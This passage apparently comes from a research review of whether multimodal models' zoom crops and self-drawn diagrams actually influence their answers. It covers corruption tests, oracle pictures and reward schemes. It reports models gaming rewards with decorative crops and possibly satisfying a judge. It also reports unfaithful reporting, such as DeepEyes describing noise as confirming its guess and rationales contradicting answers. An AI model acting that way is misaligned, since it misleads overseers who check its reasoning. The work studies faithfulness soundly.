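DeepEyes was as accurate with random crops as with real ones, so leaked text can't be the main reason it did well in Liu and colleagues' test. In one example, it guessed that a glove was rubber and requested a close-up to confirm this. It received coloured noise instead, but wrote that the glove was indeed made of flexible, rubber-like material and never mentioned the noise. Thyme's result means less because Thyme made only about one zoom request for every ten questions, so there were few crops to corrupt. Pixel-Reasoner depended more on its crops in other tests. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of nearly 2,000 questions, its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 49.3%.

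Accuracy fell sharply for the other three models, mostly because they detected that something was wrong. Mini-o3 often generated text saying it had missed the object and then tried again, which raised its average number of crops from 2.1 to 9.1 per question. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and made the models answer when they reached the limit, to separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of running out of attempts. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3.

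Even these figures overstate how much the models normally gain from zooming in. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no crops, so losing the evidence in them should lower its score by about 7 points. It lost 18 points when it was given random crops and forced to answer. The other 11 points probably come from irrelevant pictures and failed attempts confusing the model. For Mini-o3, loss of evidence would explain only about 5 of the 51 points it lost.

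### The influence of a single crop

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each crop shifted the model's preference among the answer options. At a given point in the reasoning, they added the marker that introduces an answer and read the probabilities that the model gave to options A to D. The gap is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They measured it after the real crop and again after a random crop, with the same text and the same zoom request before both:

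Visual Evidence Gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before the model zooms in, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one. The gap rose by 0.5, but a rise of 0.1 would have occurred with an irrelevant picture. The content of the crop therefore contributed 0.4. In practice, Wang and colleagues averaged over three random crops. The averages on V* were:

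| Model | Rise after real crop | Rise after random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Crops with almost no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

Zooming in raised DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer by 0.412, but an irrelevant crop raised it almost as much. Most of the rise therefore came from requesting a crop, so the rise alone would overstate the effect of what the crop showed. The content of the crops mattered more for Qwen3-VL-8B, although it made 64% of its requests when the gap already exceeded 0.95, leaving almost no room for improvement. Its other requests produced an average gain of 0.55.

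To find out which runs benefited from zooming in, Wang and colleagues sorted them into four groups. A run is "calibrated" if at least one crop helped and the model stopped in time. It is "Calling Without Looking" if the model was already nearly certain of the right answer before its first request, or if no crop raised the gap by at least 0.01. It is "Looking Without Planning" if a crop helped but the model either kept zooming after becoming nearly certain or reached the limit. The fourth group contains runs with no zooming.

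All of Qwen3-VL-8B's 6.9-point gain over answering without zooming came from its calibrated runs, which made up 21% of the total. Another 71% of its runs were Calling Without Looking. Wang and colleagues call this kind of overall gain an "illusion" because it makes zooming look effective in general when most runs don't benefit from it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, partly because of how the groups are defined. Runs in which the model already knew the answer had little room to improve, so the gains had to come from other runs. The rule also counts only crops that helped. If one crop pushed the model strongly towards a wrong answer and no other crop helped, the run is classed as Calling Without Looking, even though the picture strongly influenced the model. Such runs do occur, since in the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the most favourable crop lowered the gap by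 0.43 on average.

Mini-o3 doesn't fit the claim well either. Its calibrated runs gained 7.3 points over answering without zooming, but the runs in which it supposedly didn't look also gained 5.5. On a test of 191 questions, the 1.8-point difference is too small to mean much.

### Drawings that the model asks for

*See2Think* (Yan and colleagues, July 2026) tests how models respond to drawings, using 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Six categories use flat diagrams, as in geometry, physics and chemistry. Two use computer-generated 3D scenes, and four use material such as everyday photographs and videos of robots.

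They first removed problems that a model could solve without seeing the image. One model wrote a detailed caption, and another tried five times to answer from the caption alone. They dropped any problem that the second model solved at least three times.

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's older o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B then solved all the remaining problems under four conditions:

- Text alone: the model reasons in words about the original image.
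- Planned drawings: the model can request edits, such as a highlight or an extra line, but nothing carries them out.
- Requested drawings: an image editor carries out each edit, and the model continues with the result in view.
- Corrupted drawings: the editor instead alters something in the image that matters to the problem, and the model isn't told.

The models nearly always chose a relevant edit, and most of the problems began when the editor drew it. In each run with requested drawings, GPT-5.4 scored the most important visual step from 0 to 1. Each model's average was between 0.96 and 0.99 for choosing a relevant edit, between 0.59 and 0.63 for rendering (whether the picture showed what the model had asked for), and between 0.69 and 0.87 for using the drawing in later reasoning. Across all 4,800 runs, 29% of the drawings were fully faithful to the request, 65% partly and 6% not at all.

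The next table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of answers whose meaning differed between the requested and the corrupted drawings.

| Model | Text alone | Planned | Requested | Corrupted | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.0 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
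| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 54.2 |

Asking models to draw raised accuracy above text alone only for o3, which solved just 3 more problems out of 1,200. Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest for using its drawings but had the lowest accuracy. A model can clearly refer to a picture in its reasoning without getting anything useful from it.

The most striking result was in geometry, where GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the problems with text alone, 60% when it planned drawings, 46% when it saw the drawings it had requested, and 55% when it saw corrupted ones.

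More than half of the fall from 81% to 46% happened before any drawing appeared. The prompts for the drawing conditions made the model work one step at a time, which may have disrupted its reasoning, while the text prompt let it write a full solution. The score fell another 14 points once the model saw the drawings. GPT-5.5 did better with false diagrams than with true ones, but a difference of 9 problems out of 100 is weak evidence that it reasons better from them. The other three models' scores differed by 1 to 3 problems between these two conditions. Only 21% of the requested drawings on flat diagrams were fully faithful to the request, so the geometry test mostly compared two sets of flawed pictures.

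### A picture can matter without helping

These four conditions measure two properties that are easy to confuse. A picture is useful if the model does better with it than without it. An answer depends on the picture if changing the picture changes the answer. Averaging the four models' accuracy within each group of problems separates the two:

| Problems | Text alone | Requested drawings | Corrupted drawings | Usefulness | Dependence |
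|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat diagrams | 47.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 | −4.5 | 0.1 |
| 3D scenes | 63.4 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 13.6 |
| Real-world material | 39.1 | 38.8 | 38.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Usefulness is the score with requested drawings minus the score with text alone, and dependence is the score with requested drawings minus the score with corrupted ones. In 3D scenes, adding the drawings made almost no difference to the score, but corrupting them lowered it by 13.6 points. The models could already count the objects in the original image, so a correct highlight added little information, but they often answered according to a false one.

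In one example, o3 had to count the objects that stood in a certain relation to another object. It answered 2 with the requested drawing and 5 with a corrupted drawing that marked the wrong relations. An agreement score would be high in both cases because each answer matched its drawing. The second answer was wrong, but the model had followed the corrupted drawing to reach it, so the drawing was a faithful part of the explanation.

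In the reverse case, where the answer is right but the diagram is wrong, the model may have sensibly ignored the diagram. That helps a student who wants the right answer, but someone who inspects the diagrams to supervise the model would prefer the answer to depend on them.

GPT-5.4's marks for how fully a model used its drawing detected dependence fairly well for 3D scenes, but not for flat diagrams. These marks don't require corrupted pictures. In 3D scenes, corrupting the drawing lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 49.8% where GPT-5.4 judged that the model had fully used it, but only from 54.7% to 51.2% where it judged that the model had ignored it. On flat diagrams, corruption lowered accuracy by just 1.1 points even in runs with full marks for use. So even when a model writes "as the added line shows", the line may not have affected its answer.

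### Supplying the correct picture

Researchers can also replace the model's picture with an oracle image. If accuracy rises, the model's own drawing was holding it back.

*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used oracle images with a two-stage geometry task. The model receives a problem, its figure and written instructions for adding auxiliary lines. It must first draw the lines on the figure, then solve the problem with its own drawing in view. One judge model compares the drawing with a correct one. Another marks the solution right only if both the reasoning and the result are correct.

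For the full comparison, they used GPT-4.1, which called OpenAI's image generator to draw. The same test included mazes, sliding-tile puzzles and two-option jigsaws. The scores, in percent:

| Task | No picture | Own picture | Oracle picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 16.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| Jigsaw | 78.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Maze, whole path | 9.4 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| Maze, single moves | 56.1 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
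| Sliding puzzle, whole solution | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Sliding puzzle, single moves | 24.0 | 25.6 | 34.7 |

On 140 geometry problems, GPT-4.1 solved one more when it drew its own lines, and another 15 when it was given the oracle pictures. Only about a quarter of its own drawings were right, which explains much of the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, correct auxiliary lines made no difference to accuracy. Whether bad drawing is the obstacle therefore depends on whether the model can reason from a good drawing.

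Zou and colleagues argue that the model's own pictures help even when they are imperfect. Their best evidence comes from the maze task, where the share of complete paths nearly doubled. But 84% of the maze pictures contained at least one square that the marking program couldn't recognise as wall, floor, start or goal, and fewer than 1% of the picture sequences were entirely correct. The model also had to state its next move in words before each picture, and working move by move may have helped more than the pictures did. Running the same procedure with blank pictures would test this.

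Oracle images also have a weakness, because a correct picture can give away the answer. In the jigsaw task, the oracle pictures show each candidate piece correctly placed, so the model only has to see which one fits. Its 98% score therefore measures visual perception more than reasoning. An auxiliary line in a geometry figure gives away much less.

The other models' geometry scores show how often, at a minimum, correct solutions came with wrong drawings. BAGEL solved 32.8% of the problems but drew the lines correctly on only 8.5%. Even if BAGEL solved every problem it drew correctly, at least 34 of its 46 correct solutions (74%) had a wrong drawing. For the 2025 version of Nano Banana, which solved 47.8% and drew 21.4% correctly, the share is at least 55%.

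*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) describes *MIRA*, a benchmark of 546 problems for which intermediate pictures should be essential. The problems are of 20 types, including geometric constructions and objects that change over time. GPT-5 solved only 16.5% of them from the original input, and no model solved more than 20%. According to Yan and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, annotators supply the intermediate pictures in MIRA, and the models don't draw any. The benchmark can therefore measure how useful a correct picture is, but not whether a model could produce one or would rely on its own.

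### Objections to the tests

A corrupted picture may change the answer because it looks strange, not because it carries false information. The kind of corruption matters. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* was 61.8% with blank images but 30.4% with random crops. In one case it attributed the blank image to a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. A plausible but irrelevant crop was harder to dismiss. The kind of corruption makes little difference for models that hardly depend on their crops. DeepEyes stayed within one percentage point of its normal accuracy on V* with random crops, noise or blank images. Liu and colleagues also found only small effects on V* when they used noise or masked the relevant object.

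Yan and colleagues had people check whether 120 of their corrupted drawings contained a relevant error, looked plausible, kept to the type of edit requested and left the rest of the image alone. Only 68 (57%) met every requirement at least partly. On those 68 problems, the number of correct answers fell from 29 with the requested drawings to 23 with the corrupted ones. This drop is larger than in the full set, which suggests that badly made corruptions hid some of the models' dependence on the drawings, but it is a difference of only 6 problems.

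A small change in net accuracy can also hide many changed answers, making the pictures seem to matter less than they do. Corruption changed 624 of GPT-5.5's 1,200 answers, yet the number of correct answers fell by only 28. Most of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another or have cancelled out. When Yan and colleagues went from planned drawings to requested ones, about 9% of answers across the four models changed from wrong to right and about 10% from right to wrong, for a net loss of one percentage point.

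Counting changed answers solves this problem but includes changes that the pictures didn't cause. Models often give different answers when they attempt a hard problem twice, especially if they are guessing. Some of GPT-5.5's 624 changes would probably have occurred even if it had seen the requested drawings both times. To estimate how many were due to the corruption, a researcher would have to run the same condition twice and subtract that rate of change. Until then, 32.7% to 54.2% are best treated as upper limits on how many answers changed because of the pictures. The fall in accuracy on 3D scenes is better evidence, because random variation would make about as many answers right as wrong.

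The hardest problem is that the text may contain the answer before the picture arrives. Corrupting pictures during the run prevents leaks from earlier pictures, but not from the model's own guesses. In about 58% of the runs that Wang and colleagues classed as Calling Without Looking, the model had written its final answer before it first requested a crop, compared with 28% of calibrated runs. If the model then sees a false picture and keeps its answer, the test doesn't show whether it would have used the picture if it had still been undecided. Chu and colleagues' pixel-only models avoid this problem because they have no text to store an answer in. For models that also write, a researcher could limit the test to problems on which the model had no clear preference before the picture appeared, as Wang and colleagues did when they reported Qwen3-VL-8B's average gain of 0.55 separately.

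## Training models to make pictures and answers agree

Corrupting a model's pictures can reveal that the model ignores them, but not why. Training experiments can help find the cause. If researchers train copies of one model with different rewards, and only some copies produce useless pictures, the reward is part of the cause.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program or judge model gives every attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring attempts more often.

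Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for zooming in at least once. A model that can already answer from the full photograph gets 1.5 points whether it zooms in on the relevant object or on a patch of sky. This reward doesn't favour the useful crop, so the model can end up making crops that play no part in its answer.

### Rewarding only the answer, or the mere presence of a picture

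Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same starting model under four reward schemes. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often the crops on V* were relevant to the model's answer and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

| Reward | Relevant | Sufficient | Crop area as a share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% |
| Bonus for zooming in | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% |
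| Bonus for sufficient crops | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% |
| Bonus for sufficient and small crops | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% |

The bonus for zooming in made the crops much worse, which is the most direct evidence that a badly chosen reward produces decorative pictures. Liu and colleagues report one result per reward scheme, so luck could explain part of the drop from 28.8% to 7.9%, but probably not all of it. Crops were also poor when the model was rewarded only for the answer and its format.

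Rewarding a model for correct answers can also leave its written reasoning in conflict with its answer. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small vision-language models judge whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". Each model wrote a rationale and then answered yes or no. People's ratings determined the correct answer.

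In one setting that rewarded only the answer, 21 answers contradicted the model's rationale. In 17 of these cases, the answer was correct and the rationale argued for the wrong conclusion. For example, one rationale argued that an image effectively warned people about flammable items near a gas stove, but the model correctly answered no. Of the 31 rationales that misdescribed the image, 27 came with a correct answer.

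These counts don't show that the reward caused the contradictions. Averaged over the four models, the rationale supported the answer about as often before training (90.3%) as after it (91.8%). Lee and colleagues suggest that such training can reinforce bad rationales that happen to precede correct answers. But in this version they applied the reward only to the words of the answer, so it could affect the rationales only indirectly. They also trained a version that applied the reward to the rationales, but left it out of their main tests of faithfulness.

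### Rewarding pictures that contain enough evidence

The best scheme in Liu and colleagues' comparison adds two rewards. The sufficiency reward, *s*, is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality reward, *m*, favours small crops:

*m* = average crop size across all attempts at the question / crop size in this attempt,

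with a maximum of 2. The total is

reward = answer reward + format reward + 0.5 × *s* × *m*.

Crop size is the number of image tokens in the crop, where tokens are the units into which the model divides a picture. If crop size averages 400 tokens across the attempts, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens gets a bonus of 1 and a sufficient crop of 800 tokens gets 0.25. A tiny crop that misses the object gets no bonus, because *s* is 0.

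Without the minimality reward, the model learned to return the whole photograph as its crop, usually twice. The judge, GPT-4o, could answer only 58% of the questions from these full-size images, so the sufficiency score also depends on how well the judge can find small objects.

The next table compares Pixel-Reasoner with the new model that Liu and colleagues built on it. Values are percentages, except for the visual effect, which is in percentage points and is again measured by swapping in crops from the wrong place. Accuracy here covers all questions, including those answered without a crop.

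| Test | Accuracy | Visual effect | Relevant | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 85.9 → 91.1 | −1.64 → −3.66 | 26.2 → 61.3 | 41.0 → 75.9 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.8 → 72.5 | −0.14 → −0.63 | 32.4 → 37.5 | 41.6 → 51.4 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 69.9 → 71.3 | −0.55 → −1.66 | 21.9 → 29.3 | 34.0 → 44.7 |

Sufficiency was both the training goal and one of the measures of success, though different models judged it in training and in evaluation. Human annotators also found that sufficiency on V* rose, from 43.7% to 71.7%, so the improvement doesn't come from exploiting one judge's biases. The crops were about as good when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with Pixel-Reasoner's data, which means different training data don't explain the improvement either.

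The visual effect is a more independent test because no reward depended on it. The published figures imply that wrong crops made seven correct answers wrong on V* and corrected none. This effect is statistically significant. The two HR-Bench results are not significant, and neither are the effects on V* when Liu and colleagues replaced the crops with noise (−3.14) or masked part of them (−2.62).

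The model also became more dependent on its written reasoning. Planting a mistake in it lowered the new model's accuracy on V* by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. The training produced much better crops, but only a small and uncertain increase in how much the answers depended on them.

Liu and colleagues didn't test diagrams drawn by the model. For those, the reward would also have to check whether the drawing is correct. Otherwise, a model could earn the sufficiency reward by writing "10" beside the hypotenuse, even with the right angle in the wrong corner.

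### Rewarding each step between words and pictures

*Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* includes such a check. "Modal isolation" is the paper's name for a failure in which a model's drawings diverge from its text, and its later text does not reflect what the drawings show. In one maze, the model planned a route in words and then drew a path through the walls. It then wrote that the path avoided every wall.

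The paper divides this failure into two transition losses:

text-to-image loss = difference between the scene the text requested and the scene in the picture

image-to-text loss = difference between the scene in the picture and the scene the next text describes.

The total loss is a weighted sum over all the steps. Suppose a model plans a right angle between the sides labelled 6 and 8, draws it between 6 and 10, and then writes that the drawing has it between 6 and 8. Both losses are high, but someone who checked only the text would find no conflict, because the plan and the later description agree.

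In practice, a judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, replaces the exact differences with a yes or no for each step. The researchers trained a separate copy of BAGEL in two stages on each of four kinds of puzzle.

- Imitation, to reduce the image-to-text loss: The researchers replaced a picture in a correct solution with a corrupted one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a continuation that pointed out the error and either carried on without the picture or asked for a new one. BAGEL learned to imitate these continuations. The size of the training set suggests that it also included the original solutions.
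- Reinforcement learning, to reduce the text-to-image loss: BAGEL received a correct solution up to a drawing instruction and drew 16 candidate pictures. A picture earned 1 if the judge found it logically equivalent to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The final answer didn't affect the reward.

Accuracy on the puzzles, in percent:

| Puzzle | Original BAGEL | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
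|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 16.7 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | 10.1 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Changing objects in a scene | 45.3 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Following a bouncing ball | 29.3 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Average | 25.4 | 67.2 | 71.0 |

Nearly all of the 46-point gain came from the imitation stage, but the paper doesn't compare this stage with training on correct solutions alone. BAGEL was trained on thousands of solved examples of each puzzle, which might have produced most of the gain without any corrupted pictures. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that supervising the transitions is necessary.

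The reinforcement learning stage is better evidence because its reward depended only on the drawings. Accuracy rose on all four puzzles, but judging from the published percentages, each test set had only about 75 to 126 problems. If that is right, the gains were between 2 and 8 problems per puzzle.

This stage also raised the average share of drawings that passed the judge's check from 64.7% to 70.9%. The share of text steps that passed fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.5%. The training signal used the same judge-based criteria, so BAGEL may have learned partly to satisfy the judge. Puzzle accuracy, a separate check, also improved, but that doesn't show whether the answers depended on the pictures. Corrupting the pictures after training would test that.

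The imitation stage could help readers even when a drawing stays wrong, because a model that learns to continue after a bad drawing leaves it in the explanation but adds a sentence saying that it is wrong.

### Training on pictures that make the right answer more likely

Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, had a model select its own training pictures. They started from ThinkMorph-7B, a version of BAGEL that draws helper pictures while it reasons. In their main experiment, each problem showed five to eight coloured shapes and asked for the colour or shape of one of them. The model drew six pictures per problem, and a frozen copy of ThinkMorph-7B scored how useful each one was:

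usefulness = log P(right answer, given the problem and the picture) − log P(right answer, given the problem alone).

If a picture raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its usefulness is log 3, or about 1.1. Because adding any second picture can change the probabilities, Chen and Huang also scored six pictures drawn for other problems. They kept the best picture for the problem only if it scored higher than at least five of those six. They obtained a verified picture for 1,092 of the 1,500 problems.

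The score responds to what the pictures show. On 500 separate problems, pictures with a box around the correct object scored 0.31 higher on average than pictures for other problems, while those with a box around the wrong object scored 0.04 lower. But before this training, a picture's usefulness had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the model then answered correctly, so a correct answer was little evidence that the picture was useful.

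Chen and Huang then used two copies of the model. The teacher copy received the problem with its verified picture, and the student copy received only the problem. Training moved the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The finished model, SelfThinker, answers only in words, so it produces no diagram that could conflict with its text.

They tested what the models could do with the verified pictures on the 1,092 problems. The middle column is a version that trained only on mazes. Accuracy, in percent:

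| Input | ThinkMorph-7B | SelfThinker, mazes only | SelfThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and verified picture | 45.9 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| Original image only | 39.7 | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Original image and the right answer in words | 40.7 | 96.4 | 99.5 |
| Verified picture only | 35.4 | 89.1 | 96.5 |

SelfThinker's 96.5% shows that the verified pictures contain the necessary information and that the model can read it. It doesn't show that the model needs these pictures, because SelfThinker scored 98.9% from the original image alone. The result may not extend to new problems, because it comes from the training problems, and Chen and Huang had chosen the pictures because they made the right answer more likely.

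The gap between 96.5% and 35.4% is also larger than the improvement in reading pictures. ThinkMorph-7B scored only 40.7% when the prompt contained the right answer, so it must have had a more basic problem than reading pictures. It often stops where it would normally draw. With drawing turned off, it gave a final answer on only 32% to 73% of the questions in five other tests. The version trained only on mazes scored 89.1% from the picture alone, so most of the gain didn't require training on these pictures.

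Researchers could test whether SelfThinker's answers depend on a helper picture by giving it the original image along with one that shows the target in the wrong colour.

SelfThinker also averaged 64.0% on seven outside benchmarks that were not marked using the usefulness score, compared with 52.7% for ThinkMorph-7B. But the same training reached 60.7% when the teacher was given no helper picture and 61.8% when it was given random noise instead. Most of the gain therefore came from the training procedure rather than from what the pictures showed.

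Even the remaining 2.2-point advantage over noise is doubtful, because 64.0% was the best of 13 training runs. The average run scored 62.4%, 0.6 points above the noise version. In a stricter test that limited how much the models could write before answering, SelfThinker beat the noise version by 5 to 23 points on four benchmarks, but that test also penalises models that take longer to reach an answer.

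### Agreement can rise without dependence

Lee and colleagues also trained their models to imitate the rationales themselves, along with the answers. Larger teacher models wrote the rationales after receiving each image and its correct answer. The rationales varied in whether they covered only the evidence for that answer or both sides, and in whether they discussed the whole scene or its details.

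To test whether an answer depended on the evidence in its rationale, Lee and colleagues edited the image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. As a control, they made visible edits unrelated to persuasiveness. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. The last two columns show how often confidence fell.

| Training | Rationale supports answer | Rationale fits image | Cited evidence edited | Irrelevant edit |
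|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 61.5 | 75.1 | 54.4 |
| Answer-only reward | 91.8 | 67.6 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
| Imitating rationales | 99.1 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 46.7 |

Imitation almost eliminated contradictions between the rationale and the answer. The training taught this almost directly, because the teachers had written every rationale to fit a known answer. GPT-5 judged whether the rationale supported the answer, and its verdicts matched people's almost perfectly. The improvement in how well the rationales fit the image is less certain, because GPT-6 Astra judged it and its verdicts matched people's only moderately (a kappa of 0.42).

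The editing test is more independent, because no training method targeted it. Lee and colleagues conclude that training on rationales improves agreement but makes answers less sensitive to the cited evidence. Subtracting the effect of irrelevant edits removes much of that loss. After this subtraction, sensitivity is 21 points without training, 13 with the answer-only reward and 19 with imitation. So imitation made the rationales and answers agree almost perfectly without making the answers depend more on the cited evidence.

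Imitation training also made a valid rationale a weaker sign of a right answer. Lee and colleagues call a rationale valid if it fits the image and supports the answer. Before training, valid rationales were on average 7 percentage points more common with right answers than with wrong ones. After imitation, the difference was 2 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 82% of right answers and 81% of wrong answers had a valid rationale.

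The subject matter may explain some of this, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an image is persuasive. In geometry, it should be harder to give a valid argument for a wrong answer.
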